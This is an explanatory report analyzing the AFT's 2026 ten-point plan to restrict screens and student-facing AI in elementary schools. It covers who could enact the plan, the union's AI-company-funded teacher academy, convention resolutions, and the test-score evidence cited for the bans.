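# The American Federation of Teachers' 2026 call to keep AI out of elementary classrooms

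## What the union asked for, and who could grant it

On May 27, 2026, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), proposed a ten-point plan for American public schools in "Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On", a speech at the National Press Club in Washington, D.C. The points that made headlines would take screens away from the youngest pupils, keep elementary pupils from using artificial intelligence (AI), and tax large technology companies. Others concern privacy, research, school funding and how teachers teach.

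The AFT is a labor union that represents teachers, school aides, university staff, nurses and government employees. A press release from its July convention puts its membership at 1.875 million (AFT, 2026). It is the second-largest teachers' union in the country, though writers often mistake it for the largest, as *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* does (Jones and Beam, 2026). *Organize, Organize, Organize* reports that the largest, the National Education Association, has 2.8 million members (Sparks, 2026), and Weingarten does not speak for them. Weingarten, a former civics teacher in Brooklyn, has led the AFT since 2008, and in 2025 she brought it into a teacher-training venture that AI companies pay for.

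### The ten points

Points 1 and 2 would limit technology. Under point 1, children from prekindergarten (about age four) through second grade (about age eight) would have no screens at school, even for tests, unless there was a "compelling reason". In *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, Weingarten (2026) gave one example, support for a student with special needs. Under point 2, elementary pupils would not use AI themselves. Older pupils could use it only with an educator supervising, and lessons in digital literacy would also require supervision by an educator. Point 2 also includes a "total ban" on "social companion" chatbots until at least age 16.

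Point 6 would protect intellectual property and academic freedom, and would help teachers understand AI and decide how to use technology in their own classrooms. The union's press release of the same day, *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On*, adds that teachers would make those decisions within state and local policy, a qualification missing from the speech. Point 7 would set a "gold standard" for safety and privacy, and companies that could not meet it could not do business with schools. Point 8 would create a research consortium to study what works in teaching, including the effects of AI and screens. The consortium would take no money from the industries whose products it studies.

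Points 3, 4, 5 and 9 have less to do with computers. Point 3 would make active learning (projects, practical experience, preparation for careers) the norm in every grade and would redesign "accountability" to match. In the speech, that word plainly refers to the tests states use to judge schools, though Jones and Beam read it as a demand on technology companies. Weingarten wanted portfolios and final projects to count. Point 4 is a solid foundation in reading, mathematics and civics. Point 5 is the well-being of students and their families, with community schools, which bring health and social services into the school building, as the model. Point 9 is more state and federal money for public schools, with none of it lost to AI or to vouchers, which use public money to pay private school tuition. Much of this is old, and Weingarten told the audience she had called for more community schools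 in her first speech as president, 18 years earlier.

Point 10 is a "tech tax" on the earnings of large technology companies and on some of their operations, to pay for the harm AI does to American families, such as lost jobs. The plan doesn't include a tax rate or a list of companies.

Weingarten said in the speech that parents must have a real say, but Jones and Beam noticed that none of the ten points gives them one and that parental consent never comes up.

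### What the two bans cover

Four terms are needed to read points 1 and 2 closely.

*Generative AI* is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. For example, a pupil can ask it for a poem about frogs, and it will write one.

*Student-facing AI* is AI that pupils use themselves. One example is Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor that elementary pupils in Newark, New Jersey, were using when Weingarten visited their schools. The district publicized the visit one day before the speech, according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology, AI restrictions*. If a teacher asks a similar program for ten fraction problems and prints them out, the pupils have not used AI, so point 2 does not apply.

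A *companion chatbot* is a program that simulates a human relationship. A seventh grader might, for example, spend study hall confiding in an invented best friend on a laptop.

A *one-to-one program* gives every pupil in a school a laptop or tablet. Weingarten complained in the speech that many school systems now do this. The ten points do not name such programs, but Point 1 would leave them little purpose through second grade. A district could keep them from third grade on.

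The screen ban would stop after second grade, while American elementary schools usually run through fifth. That is narrower than the *Education Week* headline, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026), suggests. The AI ban would cover all of elementary school, but it applies only to pupils' own use. Teachers could still use AI to plan lessons, and the union trains them to do it. Weingarten said this was not a call for "an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire" (a Chromebook is a cheap laptop common in American schools), and repeated those words in a June column, *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning* (Weingarten, 2026).

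The union's documents are loosely worded in places and do not quite agree. In the speech, the ban on companion chatbots lasts "until at least age 16". On the union's campaign page, *Devices Down. Eyes Up. Hands-On*, it lasts "through age 16", which would add a year. In the press release, Weingarten demands an "immediate end" to student-facing AI in elementary schools, but the speech includes no date for this.

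The larger gap is that the ten points don't define AI. Sparks gave digital tutors as an example of what the union wants out of elementary schools, and chatbots clearly count too. But many mathematics programs choose the next problem by analyzing a child's earlier answers, and search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links. It is unclear whether those are student-facing AI. Teachers in Seattle had to define AI when they drafted contract language a month after the speech. The Seattle Education Association's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal #1* (2026) defines an AI system as any software that performs tasks that typically require human intelligence, including pattern recognition and data analysis. That definition might cover a spelling checker. Its breadth suits a clause meant to protect jobs, but a rule that broad would be hard to follow in a fourth-grade classroom.

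Oddly, the ban in point 1 also has an exception for compelling reasons, while the ban in point 2 has none. A second grader with a disability could therefore have a tablet, but nothing in the plan allows a fourth grader who cannot write by hand to dictate to an AI program. Federal disability law might require the school to provide the program anyway, and the union probably did not mean to exclude that child.

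### Three pupils, one school day

Under the union's proposal, a first grader would read from paper books, count with blocks and spend part of the morning in play, which Weingarten described as the form active learning takes for the youngest children. Her teacher would test her reading in conversation or on paper instead of on a tablet. A classmate who cannot speak could keep the tablet that speaks for him, under the exception. The teacher could still use a chatbot to draft worksheets. It is unclear whether she could show the class a five-minute film, because "no screens for students" could cover only the devices children handle or also the screen on the wall.

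Her brother is in fourth grade. He may use his school laptop to type a story, look up a map or take the state's online test. He may not ask a chatbot to explain long division, and his class may not make pictures with an image generator, even with the teacher supervising, because the supervision rule begins only after elementary school. In the afternoon his class works on a school garden, one of the projects Weingarten described.

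Their cousin is 14 and in ninth grade. In history she asks a chatbot for the arguments against a constitutional amendment and checks its answer against a textbook while the teacher goes from desk to desk. The plan permits this. Later her class prepares a proposal on a local problem to present to town officials, another of Weingarten's examples. That evening she wants the chatbot's help with an essay at home, where no educator is present. The plan requires that all student-facing AI "must be supervised by educators", but the union has not settled whether this rule applies only at school or also forbids most AI homework. The total ban on companion chatbots would apply to the one on her phone, even at home, until she is at least 16.

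### Who has the power

Weingarten's speech did not put these demands into effect, because a union president can't give orders to a school board, a legislature or a company. On July 18, 2026, the union's convention made the main demands official union policy by adopting a resolution, AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution uses the verbs "advocate", "oppose" and "support", which commit the union to campaign but don't bind anyone else. The delegates also changed the exception to the screen ban from any "compelling reason", as in the speech, to students with disabilities "or other compelling educational needs". They did not say who would judge the need.

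The power to grant the demands is spread across 50 states and about 13,000 school districts, because the United States has no national school system. The U.S. Department of Education's *An Overview of the Department of Education* describes education as "primarily a State and local responsibility", and Weingarten said much the same. Education Week (2024) explained that state lawmakers and local school boards largely determine what schools teach, and the federal department does not.

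| Point | Who could put it into force |
|---|---|
| 1. No screens through second grade | School districts; state legislatures |
| 2. No student-facing AI in elementary school; supervision for older pupils | School districts; state legislatures |
| 2. No companion chatbots before 16 | State legislatures or Congress; districts only on school devices and networks |
| 3. Active learning and new accountability | Districts for teaching; states and Congress for testing |
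| 4. Literacy, numeracy, civics | States and districts |
| 5. Well-being and community schools | Districts and states, with federal money for food and health |
| 6. Intellectual property, academic freedom, teachers' say | Congress for copyright; employers and unions by contract |
| 7. Safety and privacy standard | Companies by contract; states and districts as buyers |
| 8. Independent research | Congress, states and foundations |
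| 9. School funding | Mostly state legislatures and local governments; Congress for the rest |
| 10. Tech tax | Congress; states under their own tax laws |

Districts and states already have the power to limit screens and AI in classrooms. A school board can refuse to buy devices and programs for its schools, and a legislature can make the same decision for a whole state. By early June 2026, Jones and Beam counted Utah as the only state with a law against screen time from kindergarten through third grade, with limited exceptions, and the Los Angeles school board had voted to stop issuing devices to its youngest pupils. A board can block a companion chatbot on a school laptop but not on a child's own phone, so the part of point 2 about companion chatbots needs a law that binds the chatbot companies or the sellers of apps.

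Congress might override such a state law. The White House published a framework for AI policy in March 2026 that calls on Congress to overturn state AI regulations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). A state's instructions to its own schools about what to buy seem fairly safe, much more so than its rules for chatbot companies, but the outcome would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

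Congress matters most for the points about money. It could levy the tech tax on companies wherever they operate, and Weingarten also asked the federal government to update intellectual property law to protect work that people make. For research, she proposed either a new body with public and philanthropic money or contracts for outside researchers from the federal Institute of Education Sciences. The second option also depends on the executive branch. Weingarten said the Trump administration had refused to distribute $289 million that Congress had appropriated for education research. Congress has a smaller role in general school funding. State and local governments provide about 90 percent of the money for public schools, according to Brookings' *What does the US Department of Education do*, so point 9 is mainly a request to the 50 state legislatures.

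Point 7 does not need legislation, because a company can bind itself by contract. In September 2026 the union announced an agreement with Microsoft on safety and privacy in schools, which it said included "legally enforceable protections" (AFT, 2026). But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. To keep other companies out of schools, as Weingarten wants, states or districts would have to write the standard into their purchasing rules.

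The union can act directly only through bargaining. Its local affiliates negotiate contracts with school districts, and Weingarten told reporters that AI would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" this year. In St. Paul, Minnesota, the district's head of human resources would not promise that no jobs would be lost to AI. The local union then won some of the first explicit AI language in an American school contract, which keeps human educators at the center, according to AFT's *Bargaining for the future*. The Seattle proposal would bar the district from replacing union members' work with AI without the union's written consent. Education Week (2025) reported that the National Education Association voted that year to draft model contract language on job protection, data collection, ethics policies and staff training.

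Nearly all of this concerns school staff. Bargaining therefore suits point 6 well but is a rather poor fit for the best-known parts of the plan, the bans on screens and pupils' use of AI. A local could still ask its district for a clause keeping chatbots out of elementary classrooms, and Weingarten wrote in June that union leaders intended to use the plan in their negotiations. Such a clause would cover only one district, and the two sides would have to renegotiate it when the contract expired.

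## How the union went from training with AI companies to restricting classroom AI

The AFT has worked with AI companies since 2023, and three of them pay for its teacher training, which it announced in July 2025. Less than eleven months later, Weingarten called for keeping AI out of elementary classrooms and defended the training in the same speech.

### Before the Academy

*Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the AFT's website, lists resolutions on AI going back to 2018. In 2023 the union adopted *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which describes "both awe and apprehension" at ChatGPT and similar programs and cites a warning from the heads of AI companies about the risk of human extinction.

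In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the labor federation to which the AFT belongs, partnered with Microsoft. The AFT helped host symposiums on AI over two summers, but Weingarten said in the AFT's July 2025 press release that the effort "never reached critical mass". Teachers in the union also drafted its "Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools", which the AFT published in 2024 to protect pupils' privacy, promote equity and keep decisions with educators. Weingarten told the National Press Club that this work began within days of ChatGPT's announcement, which she placed in 2024, but that date must be wrong because the union's 2023 resolution mentions ChatGPT.

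In July 2024 the union's convention passed a resolution on AI that the executive council had proposed. Education Week (2024) reported that it called for transparency, corporate responsibility, respect for intellectual property and protection of workers' rights and privacy. The United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City affiliate, had submitted two other proposals. One of them, in the AFT's 2024 book of proposals, was about training teachers to use AI. A year later the UFT was a partner in providing such training.

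### What the Academy is and what it teaches

The National Academy for AI Instruction is a training center for teachers in Manhattan. *An Uncomfortable Union* (Cherkin and Champney, 2026), an essay that attacks the arrangement, says Weingarten signed the agreement on June 10, 2025, alongside UFT president Michael Mulgrew and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The partners announced it on July 8. The AFT's executive council formally voted to endorse it on July 22, six weeks after the signing, in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*.

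The July release gives two slightly different accounts of where the idea came from. Weingarten traced it to the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft, but the release also credits Roy Bahat, an AFT member who runs Bloomberg's venture capital arm, with proposing it first, and names him to the Academy's board.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are to pay $23 million over five years for the training. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) gives the split as $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic. The union aims to train 400,000 educators by 2030, about a tenth of the country's teachers, so the funding comes to $57.50 each. That would not cover many hours of in-person training in Manhattan, and the union's plan relies on online courses as well as workshops.

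The union is formally in charge, as the council resolved that the AFT would remain the "lead educational voice" and that educators would have "robust representation" on decision-making bodies. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) reported that in practice teachers train other teachers, with limited support from the developers. Besides goodwill, the companies get product research, even if teachers also gain from it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at the launch that teachers would have the opportunity to tell technology companies how to make AI that serves children better, and the release includes a promise of "feedback cycles" to refine the tools.

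Sparks attended a session at the UFT's headquarters on March 18, 2026, where about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with some independence. A science teacher wanted one that would check his lessons for gaps and confusing wording. A special education teacher was building agents to help write and monitor the individual plans that federal law requires for pupils with disabilities. Others made agents that write to parents about field trips or discipline in the teacher's own style, following district and union guidelines. Sparks also reported some experts' concern that teachers who delegate these letters may remember less about the families.

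Teachers had trouble with privacy because an agent needs detailed information about a child's disability to give useful advice, and they said it was often unclear what data might identify a pupil. When the Academy began, Education Week (2025) had described a simple remedy, which was to ask for five reading goals for a fifth grader with dyslexia without giving the child's name.

By June 2026 the most popular class was on a different subject, which Weingarten described as critical thinking and *cognitive offloading*, or handing a mental task to a tool. A pupil who has a chatbot outline an essay has offloaded the part of the work that teaches planning. In the class, teachers learn how to keep pupils struggling with a problem long enough to learn from it.

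It is unclear how many teachers the Academy has trained. The figure of 400,000 that the union and the press repeat is a goal, and a running total is hard to find. Reaching that goal within five years would require training 80,000 teachers a year, or holding 1,600 sessions a year the size of the one in March.

### What changed Weingarten's mind

In her June column, Weingarten wrote that her unease about young people and technology turned into alarm during a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation* and was a guest of the union's book club. He described how technology was making many children "sedentary, solitary, anxious and depressed" and probably harming their attention and schoolwork. She called this her "OMG moment". She developed the plan after reading research, talking with parents and educators, and looking at what her own grandchildren were doing.

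The column doesn't date the conversation, and she wrote it after the speech, so her account is hard to check against what the union was doing at the time. Her account also explains some parts of the plan better than others. In the speech, she cited Haidt on cellphones and social media, which helps explain a ban on screens for six-year-olds but is less relevant to a ban on AI tutors in fourth grade. For that ban, she relied on cognitive offloading and on the skills children need to build for themselves, such as persistence and getting along with others.

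Politics probably contributed to the change too, though Weingarten did not say so. Limiting technology in classrooms was already a popular cause when she called for it in May 2026. AFT's *2026 Committee Reports, Volume Two* (2026) reports that 43 states had laws or policies on phones in school by April 2026.

She criticized the three companies more narrowly than the industry as a whole. Sparks reported from the Press Club that she said they had "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum, but had been slower to accept the union's privacy and safety terms because they would have to change their products. In the speech, she said the three had agreed to the terms "in principle" but that the deal was not yet final.

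### The visit to Newark

Weingarten visited Park Elementary in Newark, where she watched pupils use Khanmigo, a product of the nonprofit Khan Academy. The AFT had promoted Khanmigo, according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten said Newark Public Schools visit confirmed her fears about AI* (2026).

Newark Public Schools' press release about the visit quotes Weingarten praising the teachers' "incredible work" and calling the visit "very instructive". A pupil in the release credits Khanmigo with helping them learn new things. In June, Weingarten recalled a very quiet room that was "basically a super duper tutoring center". She said pupils had told her that Khanmigo reinforced what they knew but taught them nothing new, and that they lit up only when a teacher took a few of them aside for a science experiment.

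Both accounts may be accurate. A host's press release is unlikely to include a guest's doubts, and pupils may well say different things to different adults. The visit can't have produced the plan, because it came a day before the speech and Weingarten said she had told the superintendent, Roger León, what she was about to propose. She said the visit reinforced a worry she already had.

Park Elementary was also an odd test case for a ban on AI in elementary schools, because it runs from prekindergarten through eighth grade. The pupils in the district's release talked about scientific notation and the Pythagorean theorem, which American schools usually teach in eighth grade. The union has not said whether "elementary" means through fifth grade or any school with the word in its name. Under the first definition, the plan would let those pupils keep using Khanmigo with a teacher supervising.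 Under the second, the ban would cover 13- and 14-year-olds in Newark but not pupils of the same age in a middle school elsewhere.

### Did the union reverse itself?

Sparks began her report on the speech by noting that the AFT had wanted a "seat at the table" with the technology companies the year before, but was now trying to keep much of pupils' AI use out of the classroom. Jones and Beam called the plan a pivot in their headline.

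The opposing view is that training teachers was always compatible with limiting children's use. Logically, this is right, since a school can train a chemistry teacher to handle acid and still keep acid away from second graders. The March training session fits this view well, because every agent Sparks described was for adults to use. Two of the people she interviewed there, a preschool aide and a third-grade teacher, work with children whom the plan would keep from using AI.

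In its earlier documents, the union wrote little about pupils using AI themselves, and what it did write was mostly hopeful. The 2024 resolution called for "equitable access to AI and advanced technologies across all sectors", so that "no group is left behind". In July 2025 the executive council resolved that AI could "help personalize instruction" and make learning "more engaging", though it also warned of bias and invasion of privacy. The release announcing the Academy promised a national model for "AI-integrated curriculum" and referred to preparing "students from all backgrounds" to thrive in "an AI-driven future".

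None of these phrases commits the union to chatbots for eight-year-olds, since a teacher can personalize instruction by having AI write three versions of a worksheet. But neither of the 2025 documents sets a minimum age or distinguishes first graders from high school seniors, and a reader in 2025 would have had no reason to expect the union to call for a ban in elementary schools.

The union's actions are stronger evidence of a change than its wording. It had promoted Khanmigo, which pupils use themselves. In January 2026, according to Cherkin and Champney, the AFT and the National Education Association signed a letter that the Consortium for School Networking, a group for school technology staff, sent to two senators. The letter distinguished unsupervised entertainment at home from the "intentional, monitored, and carefully curated use of technology in schools". Four months later, Weingarten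 told the Press Club that "all this tech has been a huge experiment on kids", and she included school-issued laptops.

The union changed its position on young children but not on teachers. The change is clearest on screens, where it had recently defended what schools were doing. On AI, it was mostly taking a position where it had none, rather than reversing an earlier commitment. Weingarten's own account of unease that became alarm is consistent with this, as is the Academy staying open.

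### The objection to the money

Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney published their essay in April 2026, a month before the speech. They compared the Academy to courses on nicotine addiction paid for by Philip Morris, the tobacco company, and quoted a description of a course that dismissed the harm nicotine does to teenagers' brains. They also argued that a union exists to protect teachers and that the AFT was helping companies that want to replace them. They asked the AFT to cut its ties with those companies.

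There was a precedent for the union breaking with a funder. The AFT received almost $11 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014. Members objected to the foundation's influence over how schools evaluated teachers, and in 2014 Weingarten announced that the union was ending the relationship. The Academy's funding is about twice as large as the Gates funding.

The claim about replacing teachers is the weaker part of the essay. Its main example, Alpha School, is a private school model that uses AI tutors instead of teachers for academic subjects, but it does not fund the Academy. The essay also lists the National Education Association among the Academy's founders, though the launch release names only the AFT and the UFT. The essay's point about incentives does not depend on either claim.

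In October the World Socialist Web Site, published by a Trotskyist party, attacked the union's dealings with Microsoft from the left. Microsoft had by then signed the union's privacy and safety standard, and the article pointed out that the other party to the contract was the Academy, which Microsoft funds. It alleged that no educators in the union had voted on the deal or been consulted. It also described the Academy as part of Microsoft Elevate, a $4 billion program that gives schools software and trains teachers on Microsoft's products, and argued that the aim was to bind a generation to those products. The article is fiercely partisan and offers no evidence that Microsoft softened the terms, but Microsoft's funding of the other party to the contract is a real conflict of interest.

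Weingarten's main reply is that educators design and run the training and the companies stay out of it. She said of the companies, "We went to them, they didn’t come to us." At a conference for education reporters in June 2026, she said the Academy's purpose was to be neither a "cheerleader" for AI nor a "detractor", according to *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?*, an article on Share My Lesson, the union's site for lesson plans. In a 2025 email to supporters, the AFT defended "sometimes controversial" approaches and said the 2024 resolution had guided its work on AI.

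There is some merit to this. If the companies hoped to buy the union's silence, they failed, because the union went on to propose a tax on large technology companies and a ban on pupils using AI in elementary schools. The tobacco comparison also fits poorly, since the training center's most popular class is about how AI can damage thinking. But the assurance that the companies did not influence the curriculum comes from Weingarten, who made the deal.

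A company can also profit from honest training. A teacher who spends a day learning to build agents will probably keep using AI products, and the best-known ones belong to the funders. One third-grade teacher at the March session had just switched from ChatGPT to Claude over privacy; both products belong to funders. At the launch, OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared the spread of AI training to the spread of electricity in the 1930s and said there was "no better place to do that work than in the classroom" (Rami, 2025, *National AI training hub for educators to open*).

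The union does not seem to need the money. Locals pay the national union a little over $20 a month for each member, according to the AFT (2026) book of proposals for its July convention. At the full rate, the companies' $4.6 million a year equals the payments for about 19,000 members, or 1 percent of the membership. The funders are therefore less likely to be able to dictate policy by threatening to leave, but it is also harder to see why the union doesn't settle the argument by paying for the Academy itself.

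### What the delegates adopted

Some members shared the critics' view and tried to make it policy. Three resolutions on AI in schools and workplaces went to the convention in Washington in July 2026. The executive council sponsored resolution 49, which contained the main demands of Weingarten's speech. The Washington Teachers' Union, the local in the capital, sponsored resolution 50, and the Illinois Federation of Teachers sponsored resolution 51. AFT's *2026 Committee Reports, Volume One* (2026) contains the full text of all three.

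| | Resolution 49 (executive council) | Resolution 50 (Washington) | Resolution 51 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' own use | No student-facing AI in elementary school; no companion chatbots before 16 | No separate rule for pupils | No separate rule for pupils |
| AI in general | A limited, supervised tool for educators | Block its use until strict regulations pass | Adopt with workers' consent; people decide on grading, discipline and hiring |
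| AI companies | Bar those that fail the union's safety standards; tax the industry | Stop them selling to members without critical analysis | No specific demand |
| The Academy | Promote it | Not named, but the union is "too close" to AI companies | Not named |

Washington's proposal was the harshest. It stated that the companies were making "thinly veiled sales pitches" and "corrupting the image and credibility of our union", which made it harder to demand strict rules. Under the proposal, the AFT would have worked to reduce teachers' workload instead of promoting AI tools. The proposal was also broader than Weingarten's plan, because it would have blocked AI for high school teachers as well as second graders until Congress or the states regulated it. Illinois's proposal was milder and focused more on jobs. It accepted that AI might bring benefits and asked for a working group with members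 from every part of the union.

The committee on labor and the economy recommended resolution 49 and marked the other two as precluded by that recommendation. As far as the union's documents show, neither of those two got its own vote. Both are missing from AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026).

Delegates added one clause to resolution 49 before adopting it. The clause, taken almost word for word from the Illinois proposal, commits the union to fight for workers' right to refuse "unnecessary, unsafe or untested AI systems" introduced without consultation, and to defend those who refuse from retaliation. This met part of Washington's request, which had also sought support for members who opt out. The final resolution leaves out Washington's criticism of the union's ties to AI companies. It instead promotes the Academy as "a trusted, educator-led initiative", a few paragraphs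 after opposing student-facing AI in elementary schools.

In a separate resolution on well-being, the delegates called for educators to act as "pedagogical gatekeepers" when schools choose technology. They also reelected Weingarten to a tenth two-year term. She told the convention that privacy talks with the companies were continuing, Sparks (2026) reported in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*. The AFT (2026) announced that Microsoft signed in September and Anthropic in November.

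## No screens through second grade

Point 1 bans screens regardless of their purpose, so it covers phonics games, digital picture books and reading tests. The evidence for the ban therefore has to apply to screens fairly generally, because a district worried about bad apps could choose better ones.

Weingarten relied on national test scores, research on reading and note-taking, and states' experience with phone bans. Almost none of this evidence comes from children in the grades the rule would cover.

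### How many young children have devices

The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency for school data, surveyed 1,490 public schools in December 2024 and found that 88 percent had a one-to-one program, which provides a device for each student (*More than Half of Public School Leaders Say Cell Phones Hurt Academic Performance*, 2025). Among elementary schools with such programs, 23 percent let pupils take the device home on school days and weekends, compared with 46 percent of schools at all levels. The agency does not report kindergarten through second grade separately.

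The Consortium for School Networking surveyed more than 600 district technology leaders in early 2026 and found that 78 percent of districts gave pupils in kindergarten through second grade a device or let them bring one (K-12 Dive, 2026). In 2020, 43 percent of elementary pupils had a one-to-one program. In an informal New York Times survey of 350 teachers, 81 percent of the elementary teachers said that pupils at their school got devices for class by kindergarten, according to ABS News Service's reprint, *350 Teachers Describe How Screens Are Taking Over Classrooms Starting in Kindergarten* (2025). Aniefuna's *Screens in Schools* (2026) cites a RAND survey in which about two-thirds of prekindergarten teachers used games on electronic devices.

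These figures show how many children have devices but not how long they use them. A story in the Arizona Daily Star describes a mother who learned that her kindergartner spent 15 to 30 minutes a day on a learning game with a cartoon penguin. Over a 180-day school year, that is 45 to 90 hours. The time bothered the mother less than the fact that her daughter came home talking about the penguin instead of her teacher and classmates.

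### Horvath's state-by-state analysis

The speech's main evidence on test scores came from Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who wrote a book against classroom technology. He used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples fourth and eighth graders in reading and mathematics every two years. He presented the result to a Senate committee, then published the method in *When Correlation Repeats Across 50 States*, a post in his newsletter, The Digital Delusion.

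Horvath assigned each state a "digital inflection year", when computers became a routine part of schooling there. He then aligned the states by that year and compared the trend in scores before and after it. Scores had been rising for years beforehand and tended to fall afterward. He estimates the effect at −1.45 points a year in fourth-grade mathematics, −1.07 in fourth-grade reading, −1.81 in eighth-grade mathematics and −1.16 in eighth-grade reading. He left out the 2022 scores so that the pandemic would not explain the result.

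It is unclear whether these numbers are the trend after the switch or the change in the trend. A state that had been gaining one point a year in fourth-grade mathematics would lose nearly six points in the four years after the switch under the first reading, but less than two under the second.

A more serious problem is that the inflection year, as Horvath defines it, is usually the year a state moved its own tests onto computers. A reader who checked five states objected in the comments that the dates marked online testing, not online teaching. Horvath conceded that he had misspoken when he told the Senate that the analysis was about one-to-one programs. A state can put its tests online with a few carts of shared laptops that its first graders may never use.

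The comparison also does not easily separate the effect of computers from that of anything else that changed in the same years. If smartphones alone had turned scores downward everywhere in 2013, and states had moved their tests online at various dates around then, lining up the states by those dates would still show scores rising before the switch and falling after it. Ruling this out requires comparing states that had switched with states that had not, in the same calendar year. Horvath likens his analysis to studies of seat-belt laws, which states passed at different times, but the figures he reports do not appear to come from such a comparison. He adds that moving the inflection years by one or two years barely changes the result. He takes this as a sign of strength, but a broad national downturn would also produce similar results when the dates were moved slightly.

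Weingarten said in the speech that "correlation is not causation", then cited Horvath's reply that the pattern recurs across states, countries, grades, subjects and years. This makes coincidence less likely, but does little to rule out a shared cause such as smartphones, which reached most of those places in the same decade.

Even if Horvath is right about older pupils, the analysis has no scores for the grades covered by point 1, because children in those grades don't take NAEP. Screen use in first grade could have affected fourth graders' scores, since they left second grade less than two years earlier, but the analysis doesn't measure it. Horvath also finds larger declines in eighth grade than in fourth and attributes this to heavier device use in later grades. If so, it would make more sense to start cutting screen use in middle school, where the plan doesn't restrict laptops.

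Surveys that ask pupils about their devices come closer to measuring classroom use. The Reboot Foundation's *2019 NAEP Data Update Memo* reports that in 2019, fourth graders who said they used tablets in "all or almost all" classes scored 15 points lower in NAEP reading than those who said they never did. That is a big gap, but it could arise without any harm from the tablets if schools give weak readers more practice software. The pattern among 15-year-olds is disputed. Adam Sparks, in *Edtech is worth fighting for*, points out that those who use devices moderately for learning at school tend to do better, and that most of the negative correlations were with leisure use. Horvath had argued in his Senate testimony that the apparent benefit of light use disappears after accounting for pupils who did badly because they were unused to taking tests on a computer.

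Los Angeles may provide a better test. Langreo (2026) reported in *How Much Time Are Students Spending on Tech in Classrooms?* that its schools are keeping classroom screens away from kindergartners and first graders starting in the 2026-27 school year. That year's kindergartners will reach fourth grade in 2030-31.

### The Education Scorecard

Weingarten said that the Education Scorecard "identifies the same correlation" as Horvath. This is a misreading, or at best a very loose one.

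The Scorecard is a project of researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, who put state test results for roughly 35 million pupils in grades three to eight on a common scale. In May 2026 they reported that a "learning recession" had begun in 2013, well before the pandemic. From 2015 to 2025, reading scores fell in 83 percent of districts and mathematics scores fell in about 70 percent, according to AEI's *Education Scorecard Looks Beyond Recovery*.

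The researchers suspect two causes other than classroom technology: the rollback of policies that judged schools by their test scores and the rise of social media among young people. They consider both likely but say it is unclear whether, or how much, each contributed (Harvard Graduate School of Education, *New Education Scorecard Finds "U-Shaped Recovery"*, 2026). Mahnken's *Anatomy of a 'Learning Recession'* (2026) also reported that they acknowledged lacking firm causal evidence. Two weeks before the speech, Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026) warned that people might conflate "social media" with technology in general, which is roughly what Weingarten did. Her fall essay, *Tapping the Brakes on Devices* (Weingarten, 2026), omits the sentence about the Scorecard but keeps the passage on Horvath.

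The other suspected cause is a change in testing policy. Thomas Kane, who directs Harvard's part of the project, blames policymakers who "switched off the early warning system of test-based accountability". In the union's release on the speech, Weingarten complained of Democrats who want to "resurrect the failures of high-stakes testing". She can't easily cite the Scorecard against tablets without also addressing what it suggests about testing. Yet reading scores also fell by 28 points across the mostly rich countries of the OECD between 2015 and 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the education blogger Joanne Jacobs. A change in American school policy can't explain that drop, but smartphones or school computers could.

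One link between social media and school devices is that pupils also reach distracting sites through school-issued laptops, many of which do not block YouTube or streaming services, according to a blog post on the National Education Policy Center's site. This seems a real problem for a 13-year-old, but the argument is weaker for a six-year-old whose tablet opens a phonics program.

The timing of the decline in scores doesn't fit classroom devices especially well either. Scores began to fall in 2013, but most elementary pupils still had no device of their own in 2020. Between 2022 and 2024, when one-to-one programs were nearly universal, mathematics scores improved at about the same pace as before 2013. Reading scores kept falling until 2024, so the timing doesn't rule out devices as a cause, but that explanation would also have to account for the recovery in mathematics.

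The Scorecard's most useful finding for the early grades is that every state that improved in reading between 2022 and 2025 was adopting comprehensive "science of reading" reforms, which change how teachers introduce young children to print. Several other states adopted many of the same reforms but have not improved, so the reforms may be necessary but not sufficient.

For the youngest pupils, screens at home are another possible cause of trouble in class. In *'Addicted to Screens'*, Heubeck (2026) reported on teachers' alarm about their youngest pupils and described a child absorbed in a tablet while a parent pushes the shopping cart. Aniefuna cites a Canadian study of nearly 2,500 children in which those with more screen time between ages two and three tended to miss more developmental milestones between three and five. That evidence is at least about young children, but it is also a correlation.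 A school rule also would not change children's screen use outside school.

### Paper, screens and handwriting

Experiments can give better evidence than test trends, because a researcher can give the same text to two groups, one on paper and one on a screen. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. An effect size of 0.2 means the average reader in the higher-scoring group would be at about the 58th percentile of the other group.

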